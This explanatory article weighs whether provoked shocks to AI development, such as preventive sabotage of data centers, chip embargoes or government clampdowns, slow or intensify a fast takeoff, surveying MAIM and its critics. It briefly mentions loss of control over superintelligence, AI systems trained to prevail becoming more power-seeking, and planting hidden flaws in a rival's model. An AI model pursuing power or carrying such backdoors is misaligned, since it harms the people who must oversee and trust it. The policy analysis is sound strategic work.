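# Whether shocks provoked by AI progress slow or intensify a fast AI takeoff

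## Shocks that AI progress can provoke, and what they can change

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. During one, governments and companies would compete for a technology that some of them expect to decide the balance of power, and a government that feared losing might try to interrupt its rival's work, for example by bombing a data center or stopping the sale of chips. A government might also interrupt its own companies' work, for instance after a serious accident. Some analysts expect interruptions to slow AI progress and so remove the reason for more of them. Others expect interruptions to drive AI projects into secrecy and state control, intensify the race, or widen the leader's advantage.

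A provoked shock is a sudden disruption of AI development that becomes more likely as AI capability rises. An attack on a data center that is about to finish a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) qualifies if the attacker struck because it feared that model. An earthquake at a chip plant does not, however long the delay, because better AI models don't make earthquakes more likely. Some cases fall in between. The political scientist Karl Mueller describes one in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the US policy research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In a war over Taiwan that AI had not caused, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken or coerce it. Such an attack is a provoked shock only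 to the extent that AI progress has made the sector a more tempting target.

The hazard is the probability per year that a shock occurs, given the situation at the time. A forecast of future capability based only on computing power, research effort and the automation of research leaves out the hazard, so it gives the speed of an uninterrupted takeoff.

### The main kinds of shock

Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining power later, and comes before the rival poses an immediate threat. A preemptive attack, by contrast, tries to forestall an attack that the attacker thinks is already coming. Possible targets include chip foundries, data centers, power plants, the models themselves, and people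 such as researchers and investors. The methods include missile strikes, cyberattack, assassination, and sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods before, mostly against nuclear programs.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The victim's response to sabotage depends heavily on how destructive the attack is and whether the victim can tell who was responsible. Mueller notes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. An intruder in a computer network might hope to stay hidden, but the attacks that are easiest to hide may also achieve the least.

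A state can also deny its rival supplies. Advanced AI needs specialized chips, the software and machines for making them, and large amounts of computing capacity, and any state that controls one of these can withhold it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would use denial to enforce common safety standards. A company or country that broke the rules could lose access to new chips, and suppliers might even switch off hardware remotely. Such an embargo follows a known violation. If a state instead withholds the same supplies merely because its rival is catching up, the rival has no rule it could obey to end the embargo.

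An accident can interrupt AI development without damaging any laboratory if a government responds by ordering a halt, revoking permissions or taking control of a project. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging incidents may become persistent as AI agents spread through economic and technical systems. A race would probably make them more frequent because, according to Brundage, companies under competitive pressure cut corners on safety and security. The likelihood of such a clampdown would then depend on how hard companies are racing as well as on how capable their systems are.

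AI progress could also provoke a financial panic. Investors who had bet large sums on rapid progress might withdraw together after bad news, leaving the next training runs without money.

### Pace, hazard and position

A shock can change how quickly the most capable systems improve (the pace of the frontier) and how likely further shocks are. It can also change the position of the competitors (who leads, and how secretly and carefully the leading projects work). It can change one of these without changing the others, and much of the disagreement about provoked shocks comes from assuming that a change in pace determines the rest.

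Damping means that a shock makes further shocks less likely by slowing AI progress. Amplification means that a shock makes further shocks more likely or more damaging, whether or not it slows progress. Both are relative to what would have happened without the shock. If a hazard keeps rising after an attack, that does not prove amplification, because the hazard might have risen faster without the attack.

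Suppose that a state destroys its rival's largest data center and delays the rival's next model by a year. That year is the setback, which is how long a shock delays a project compared with its course without the shock. But the rival now has a reason to retaliate, to rebuild underground, and to stop publishing anything about its progress. The attacker used to learn of new models from press releases, and now it has to guess. If it assumes the worst, it may strike again, and sooner than it would have struck if it had left the data center alone. The attack has slowed progress but raised the hazard, so it has amplified the danger.

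Time complicates the matter further. With a constant hazard *h* per year, the probability of at least one shock in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). Take a hazard of 0.10 and a takeoff of two years, numbers chosen only for illustration: the probability is about 18 percent. If a shock stretches the remaining takeoff to four years and leaves the hazard where it was, the probability of another shock before the end rises to about 33 percent. To bring it back to 18 percent the slowdown would have to halve the hazard. So even a shock that does damp the yearly hazard may leave the takeoff as a whole more dangerous, if the hazard falls by less than the takeoff lengthens. (A longer takeoff may have other benefits, such as more time for safety research, which this arithmetic ignores.)

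How sabotage changes the projects' relative positions depends on who attacks whom. The lead is the time by which the most advanced project is ahead of the next one. If a lagging state sabotages the leader, the lead shrinks and the frontier slows, but if the leader sabotages a laggard, the lead grows and the frontier may not slow at all. An embargo imposed by the leader has a similar effect if it succeeds. A project with a long lead can use some of that time to test its systems, though nothing obliges it to, and a project in a close race has less time to spare. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for it to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so.

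### Why the hazard might rise during a takeoff

War destroys things that both sides value, so for any war there should be some settlement that both would have preferred. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives three reasons why rational states may still fail to reach one: they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the thing they quarrel over may be impossible to divide. The case for a rising hazard of war is that a takeoff would make at least the problems of trust and information worse.

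States keep many of their promises today because they expect to deal with each other again, and a government that breaks an agreement or starts a nuclear war can expect its rivals to retaliate. Rapid technological change weakens this restraint. A state that got far enough ahead might be able to prevent any retaliation, and then little would hold it back. Its rival can foresee this and conclude that fighting now is better than trusting the leader later, which is the commitment problem in its simplest form. Similarly, if a future technology would let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, the side that expects to be the victim has a reason to act before the technology arrives.

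The leader may also have reasons to attack. If new technology favors attackers over defenders, even a state that is clearly ahead might strike a weaker rival to stop it from developing something dangerous.

Rival states' information about each other gets worse because there is more to know and it matters more. A state may have a technological advantage that it cannot demonstrate, even on a small scale, without teaching its adversary how to respond. Its adversary may also imagine an advantage that does not exist. Leaders would have to judge all this quickly, with no similar episode to learn from, and some sensible leaders would misjudge it. National pride could leave fewer settlements that their citizens would accept.

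This reasoning ties the hazard to the speed of change, so it gives some support to damping, since slower change gives leaders more time to bargain and learn. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would disagree. She locates the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about one another's capabilities and intentions, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. If she is right, a shock that delays AGI prolongs the dangerous period, and if it also makes projects more secretive, it removes the transparency that her more hopeful case depends on. Brundage takes the opposite view, that speed itself is destabilizing. Their positions partly overlap, however, because both worry about a race that is fast and opaque.

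The effect of a very large shock on survivors' attitudes is harder to predict. After a nuclear war, the surviving powers might fear dangerous technology and hold back, or fear each other and rush to develop it. Restraint seems more likely if people remember the catastrophe as an accident of technology than as an attack by an enemy, though nobody can be very confident about either outcome.

### Reasons to expect a low hazard

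None of this establishes how probable an attack is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by two RAND researchers (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), is the most direct study of preventive attack on AI, and it rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms. It sets out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

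Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the variables from the later version in his newsletter, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*. There are four:

- the character of the expected shift in power
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger

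An attack looks attractive only if a government's answers to most of these questions are alarming at once. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can expect to catch up and has little reason to gamble on an attack. If the rival's computing power sits in many dispersed, well-protected data centers, a strike would cause little delay. (Protecting an AI project by fortifying, dispersing, duplicating or concealing it is called hardening.) If the strike might start a general war, it could be as bad as the threat it was meant to remove. The estimate is low partly because all these conditions have to hold together.

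The pressure becomes serious when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for whoever reaches AGI first. The estimate therefore depends on what leaders believe. A government that adopted these beliefs would face a very different calculation from the one most governments seem to have made so far.

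Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The likelier attacker would then be the state that already has AGI, and it would strike the projects behind it. This would increase its lead, and the frontier could keep moving at its old pace. In the more commonly imagined case, a frightened laggard strikes the leader, which at least slows the frontier. A theory that shocks calm a takeoff by slowing it has to account for the possibility that the most probable large attack would not slow the leader.

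Fearon has deeper doubts, even though the argument for a rising hazard borrows so much from him. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he denies that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, and so rejects the main military reason to fear coming second. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An AGI-driven economic boom in America or China would not change that.

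To escape this condition, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that completely disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. Intelligence, however great, cannot supply information that does not exist yet. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route of attack, no one can predict the route before the order goes out. An adversary could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Fearon allows one exception, highly effective mind control, and observes that in such a world nuclear deterrence might not be among the five most pressing problems.

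If he is right, a state that loses the race to AGI can still protect its vital interests, so it has less reason to start a war to avoid losing. He does see some danger. Short timelines could bring panicked responses. States that felt their deterrent weakening would build more weapons to restore it, which would create its own dangers, and in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. But he thinks the larger threat comes from individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. That threat would give governments a reason to clamp down rather than to attack each other.

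The argument is strong on invasion but weaker on the other things a government might fear. A regime could survive militarily and still fear being overtaken economically, or propaganda that turns its own people against it, and Fearon himself expects AI to make subversion worse. Nuclear weapons also deter large attacks better than small ones. Mueller is certain that below some threshold a subtle, limited or ambiguous attack would run little or no risk of a nuclear response, although neither side can be sure where the threshold lies. Deterrence may therefore shift the danger toward cyberattacks and covert sabotage without eliminating it.

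### What leaders believe

These arguments all concern what AGI could do or how quickly it might arrive, but a government deciding whether to attack has only its own estimates of both. Mueller therefore argues that the rate of progress toward AGI and the real effects of reaching it "matter less than decisionmakers' beliefs and expectations about those matters." Even if Fearon is entirely right about nuclear deterrence, a leader who hasn't absorbed his argument might still order an attack. Strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AGI race could feel a similar desperation.

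The hazard can therefore jump after a leaked memo or an executive's boast, even if capability has hardly changed, and it can stay low during rapid progress if the people in charge are unimpressed. Mueller advises the leader in the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI, but concedes that the US government has little influence over this messaging compared with companies that want to encourage investment.

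Clark sees a dilemma in this for people who advise governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI may become could be more inclined to attack, but keeping them uninformed would also be irresponsible.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that China has capable intelligence services and that American AI projects probably cannot keep them out. Whether China's leaders believe that American superintelligence would disempower China is therefore closely related to whether it really would. IAPS also gives a reason why the two might differ: a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Mueller raises a different possibility, that Chinese leaders would be content to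 let the Americans get there first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be a priority.

American thinking about attack has become more explicit. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. Nor does he find that AGI is yet the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley.

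Stokes recommends that US policymakers hold a simulated crisis in which officials work through when and how the US could intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The press made the exercise sound like a proposal for war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) opened by suggesting that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centers "to smithereens." The passage it goes on to quote is less dramatic. It says that a lagging state might sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

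The headline exaggerated, but it had some basis. In early September 2026, a week after the report came out, Stokes told an online audience that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government should start working out what intelligence would justify action against Chinese data centers. An analyst in Beijing following the episode would have new reason to think Washington might one day attack, whether or not anyone in the US government planned to.

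## The argument that shocks slow AI progress and reduce the danger

If the Chinese government came to expect an American attack on its data centers, it might bury them, or hurry to finish its work before the attack came. It might also slow down, so as to give Washington no reason to attack. According to the damping argument, slower progress makes the next attack less likely, whether a government chooses the slowdown or an attack imposes it. The argument has four premises:

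1. Faster AI progress alarms rival states or domestic regulators.
2. They respond by taking away something that AI developers need, such as chips, data centers, electricity or legal permission.
3. AI progress slows as a result.
4. Slower progress alarms rivals and regulators less.

If all four are true, another shock becomes less likely, and AI progress should settle near the fastest pace that capable rivals will tolerate.

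The second and third premises mean different things for an actual attack and for the threat of one. An actual attack has to destroy or withhold something that the rival cannot quickly replace. A threat can work without destroying anything, because the rival slows itself down, but only if the rival's leaders believe that the attack would come, that it would do real damage, and that restraint would spare them. The first and last premises matter in both cases. An effective threat is also hard to study, because a takeoff that governments had slowed out of fear would contain few shocks to count.

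Regulators can stop a company's AI work more easily than foreign rivals can, because they can inspect its laboratories and order a halt without military force. Most objections to the argument that shocks slow AI progress therefore concern states acting against each other.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of the argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that a state with the only superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If that state lost control of the system, the system might threaten everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would try to disable the project before it was complete.

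*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics and explains its reasoning in more detail. They argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. (Fearon's doubts about that escape apply here too.) Because of the commitment problem, an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. A country only months ahead might then gain a large lead over everyone else.

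They also think that today's AI projects are easy to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot for a state to move underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

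The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from mild measures to severe ones. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the steps. A state would begin with covert sabotage of the rival's AI project, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down. It also suits an attacker that doesn't know whether the milder measures will be enough.

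MAIM's proponents recommend several measures to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would discuss which AI projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond to them. They would build data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and avoid hardening them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They would also let each other verify where chips were and what data centers were doing, so that nobody attacked a center that only ran a consumer service.

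The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because its own attack would bring devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state instead holds back because it expects rivals to wreck its AI project before it succeeds. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the case, the proponents hope this expectation will deter states from seeking AI supremacy at all, so that nobody would need to attack.

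Hendrycks and Khoja think the policy would help even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less provocative research methods if rivals made their threats conditional on an intelligence recursion. If it continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

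### A slower race that does not stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the same institute as Abecassis, describe a similar situation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In "Threat of Sabotage," one of four paths they consider for the coming years, countries keep their own AI capabilities low because they fear interference from rivals. Some sabotage may occur, but the threat alone might be enough, and the countries need not sign any agreement.

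For Barnett and Scher, the stability of this arrangement depends on how well countries can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time. Breakout time is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of capability. The condition for stability is then

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If a country needs four months to discover a hidden project and two more to disable it, the arrangement is stable only when a breakout takes longer than six months. Countries could discover projects sooner by letting each other monitor AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over foreign territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip plants, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

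Several things could upset the balance. If a country already had AI systems that could automate AI research, its breakout time might be very short even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their best systems, and it would be hard to prove that they had. It would also be awkward to secure laboratories against terrorists and criminals while leaving them open to spying and sabotage by foreign governments. And sabotage may eventually stop working if each side keeps strengthening its defenses.

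Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to expect the balance to worsen over time. They argue that racing is not in any country's interest and consider deterrence as an alternative. Mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but they find it implausible that it would stop AI progress permanently. AI improves partly through better algorithms and hardware, and neither requires a huge concentration of chips in one place. As these gains accumulate, developers will eventually be able to pass the old frontier without a large data center. In Barnett and Scher's terms, breakout times shrink while detection becomes harder, so a threat that works now may stop working within five years.

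Even a temporary slowdown could help by giving researchers time to make AI systems safer and governments time to negotiate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states locked in mutual deterrence would train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI, or whether it carries more or less risk of nuclear escalation than an open race.

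Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about war. They rate the risk of war under the threat of sabotage as high, the same as if an American national project raced for global control, and higher than if today's light regulation continued. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under the threat of sabotage than in either of those cases. These ratings are their own judgments, and they rate the international halt they favor as the best scheme. If they are right, the threat of sabotage could slow AI and still make war more likely than it is now.

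### Seeing what a rival is doing

A rival has to know when to be alarmed, and in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would. Governments can watch chips, computing power and data centers fairly easily, but new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much and are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

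Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for a leap toward superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing. The damping argument requires responses to track the pace of AI progress, and neither of these would.

Spying would help only up to a point. An agent who learns how advanced a rival is may also steal its methods, so both sides have reason to keep spies out. Both also have reason to spread false information that makes them look further behind. Rapid progress makes this worse, because a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can either wait for better evidence and risk being too late, or attack on the evidence it has. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

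Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they reply that it does so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the transparency they propose would improve visibility. They also say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race. It gives less support to the damping argument, which requires states to notice a rival's slowdown as well as its progress. A government that cuts back its research is no safer if its rival assumes it has only hidden the work.

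The proponents would use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency through inspections, but Abecassis points out that a state can only threaten to punish what it can already see. To get around this, it might have to threaten things that are not clearly connected with dangerous AI. The observability objection therefore holds, at least until some form of inspection exists. It is strongest for a very rapid takeoff or one driven by better algorithms, and much weaker for a race that still depends on enormous data centers.

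### Where to draw the line

Even if governments could see everything, they would still have to decide which development justified an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive much earlier in some fields than in others. Many of its benefits would take years to become a practical advantage, because people would have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. If so, no single step would give one state absolute dominance or be an obvious moment to attack.

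Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to provoke anyone, which they call a "salami slicing problem."

The defenders reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that rivals should disrupt any huge fleet of AI systems that is designing the next generation without human help. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, though there may be other reasons for that. IAPS gives a similar example in its review of the debate. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot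 it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond. If statements don't make the red line clear, an early act of minor sabotage can show a rival where it is.

The reply about ambiguity is persuasive, but drawing the line at full autonomy is less so, because AI takes over research gradually. Abecassis expects AI's help to researchers to keep growing smoothly, and a laboratory might never officially reach full autonomy if it kept a few people nominally in charge. By the time it had clearly crossed the line, very little time might remain. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this by suggesting that states could commit to earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals can monitor both, but a state that observed either line would have to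 postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI.

Mazarr's objection also applies to the first premise. If progress is gradual and uneven, neither side necessarily ever faces sudden defeat, and the hazard of a major attack stays low however fast AI improves. He proposes that the United States and China improve their intelligence, keep investing, make their societies more resilient, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and aims to avoid disrupting American progress. Under either proposal, the hazard could fall without AI progress slowing.

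Mazarr concedes that his picture of a thousand small steps would change if one profound threshold appeared. The picture also fits a slow transition better than a fast takeoff, in which the steps might all fall within a year or two, leaving leaders little chance to notice that each one was small.

### Carrying out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. A developer can rebuild a data center, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites. Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized it more broadly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They feared that each side would watch the other with near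 paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

They raised a further difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it might as well take the chance that no attack comes.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth *V* to a government, that the project costs *c*, and that sabotage stops it with probability *q*. Going ahead is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *c* on average, and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/*V*. If the project costs a tenth of *V*, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time, and if it costs a hundredth, more than 99 percent. MAIM assumes that leaders see superintelligence as a route to total dominance. That belief makes rivals willing to attack, but it also means that *V* is enormous, which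 makes the government in the lead very hard to deter.

The calculation undervalues giving up, which may be worth much more than nothing if the rival gives up too, because neither side then has to fear defeat. IAPS thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also be willing to restrain its own. Governments may also be reluctant to risk huge investments. If these considerations don't persuade a government to give up, the attacker would have to threaten harm beyond the loss of the project, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous than sabotage alone.

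The attacker may be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States might also dismiss their threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

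Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are judging MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAIM does not require retaliation after an attack, and it can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This answers some of the objections, including Wildeford and Delaney's worry about attribution, but it doesn't remove the attacker's fear of what the victim will do next. To address that fear, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder, since a state that begins with small acts of sabotage can show its resolve before it has to risk much. They also expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

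Some of this is convincing for cyberattacks, which rivals already carry out against each other. IAPS adds that sabotage might work without destroying anything. If China planted a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might hesitate to trust the model with military work. But a state confident of its defenses could ignore such attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI systems will get good at finding and fixing the weaknesses that cyberattacks exploit, leaving missiles as the only effective threat. Cyberattacks, the more believable threat, might then do too little damage, and a rival might not believe that a state would fire missiles.

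MAIM also depends on shared beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that leaders will restrain themselves only if they think their rivals regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that has not heard of MAIM, or thinks it fanciful, will not slow down because of it.

### Whether a slower race is less alarming

The last premise, that slower progress alarms rivals less, has received less attention than the others. A defender of MAIM, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that a state's security depends more on the gap between its AI and its rival's than on the absolute level of either. The gap in capability is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lead in time. If progress becomes ten times faster, the gap becomes ten times larger, even if the laggard is still only six months behind.

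This is probably the best support for the premise. If both sides slow down and the leader stays six months ahead, the gap in capability shrinks and the laggard has less to fear. Sabotage by the leader has the opposite effect because it lengthens the lead. The same commenter counts the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft could therefore reduce the hazard without slowing AI progress.

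A slower race would not reassure every rival. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI program, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A slowdown gives China time to catch up, but it does little for Russia unless Russia can use the time to negotiate or to get the technology from someone else.

Oscar Delaney, who had co-written the skeptical article with Wildeford, later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument in the IAPS review, where he gives the views as his own. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen,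 he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

Delaney presents the 25 percent as the chance that the whole process slows AI by at least six months. By his definitions, however, a six-month delay requires only the first two conditions, which together have a 42 percent probability. The 25 percent is the chance that both conditions hold and the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 percent, China's attacks cause a long delay and the United States refuses to yield. Progress slows in those cases, but the danger may well grow.

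Even in the 25 percent case, Delaney leaves open whether the two countries could keep up their restraint for years. Without reliable verification, each would have reason to suspect the other of preparing a secret breakout, and to begin one first.

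## The argument that shocks drive AI projects into secrecy and faster racing

The argument for amplification is that a government hit by sabotage may refuse to back down. It might guard and hide its AI work and take it over from private companies. It might spend more and test less, because the attack has convinced it that AI will decide the balance of power, and it might retaliate. If the attacker was already ahead, the victim falls further behind whatever it does.

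Any of these developments could make the next shock more likely or more damaging. Each could also happen without the others; a government may retaliate without hiding its projects, for example. Each depends on a chain of steps, some of them doubtful.

### Protection, secrecy and state control

An attack shows a government that its country's AI projects are vulnerable. The government protects them, hides their work, and takes control of them, since no company can defend itself against a foreign military. The rival then faces a military project that it can no longer see into and could stop only with a heavier attack, so it has more reason to strike early and hard.

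Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways of discouraging an attack on AI into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, "threaten and respond" makes the consequences look too severe, and "reassure and reward" makes leaving the project alone look more attractive. A state can protect its project with active defenses that stop missiles before they arrive, or with concealment and deception that leave the attacker unsure where to aim. Thicker walls, better software and closer vetting of staff make each target harder to damage or corrupt. Spare data centers, some perhaps in allied countries, let work continue after an attack destroys one. A state can also preempt an attack by destroying its rival's means of attack first.

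The best-known forecast of a state takeover is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, perhaps under something like a defense contract. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers against sabotage and outright attack. Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories would help trigger the project.

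He offered this mainly as a prediction, but he also considered it the only sane option. He doubted that any private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal a finished model. In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he complained that the labs claimed to be building the most powerful weapon in American history but compared their security with that of ordinary startups.

A government could take control without buying or seizing a company. The Defense Production Act lets the US president direct the distribution of essential materials and facilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a president might use it to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project, which would effectively ban the largest training runs elsewhere. Experts disagree about how likely this is and whether it would be feasible without the approval of Congress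 or the courts.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has not come true so far. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But his forecast runs until 2028, and a foreign attack might lead to such measures even though two years of rapid progress have not.

A takeover would be expensive. Mueller points out that a state bears most of the burden of protection up front, whether or not an attack ever comes. That burden includes money and the efficiency lost to duplicated investments and tighter security. It grows quickly because an attacker can choose among so many targets. A government that fortifies its data centers but neglects their power supply may gain very little. Companies that doubt the danger will resist paying, and the more valuable they think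 it is to reach AGI first, the more they will resent anything that slows them down.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how hard it would be to secure a US government project to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, data center builders and AI researchers. They found that American data centers depend on key components from China, many of which a Chinese agency could use for spying or sabotage. Moving that production to the United States would take years. A large fraction of the leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, so a project with strict vetting could lose many of its best people. Harris and Harris still want the government to start working on security, because they think it can't be added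 at the last minute.

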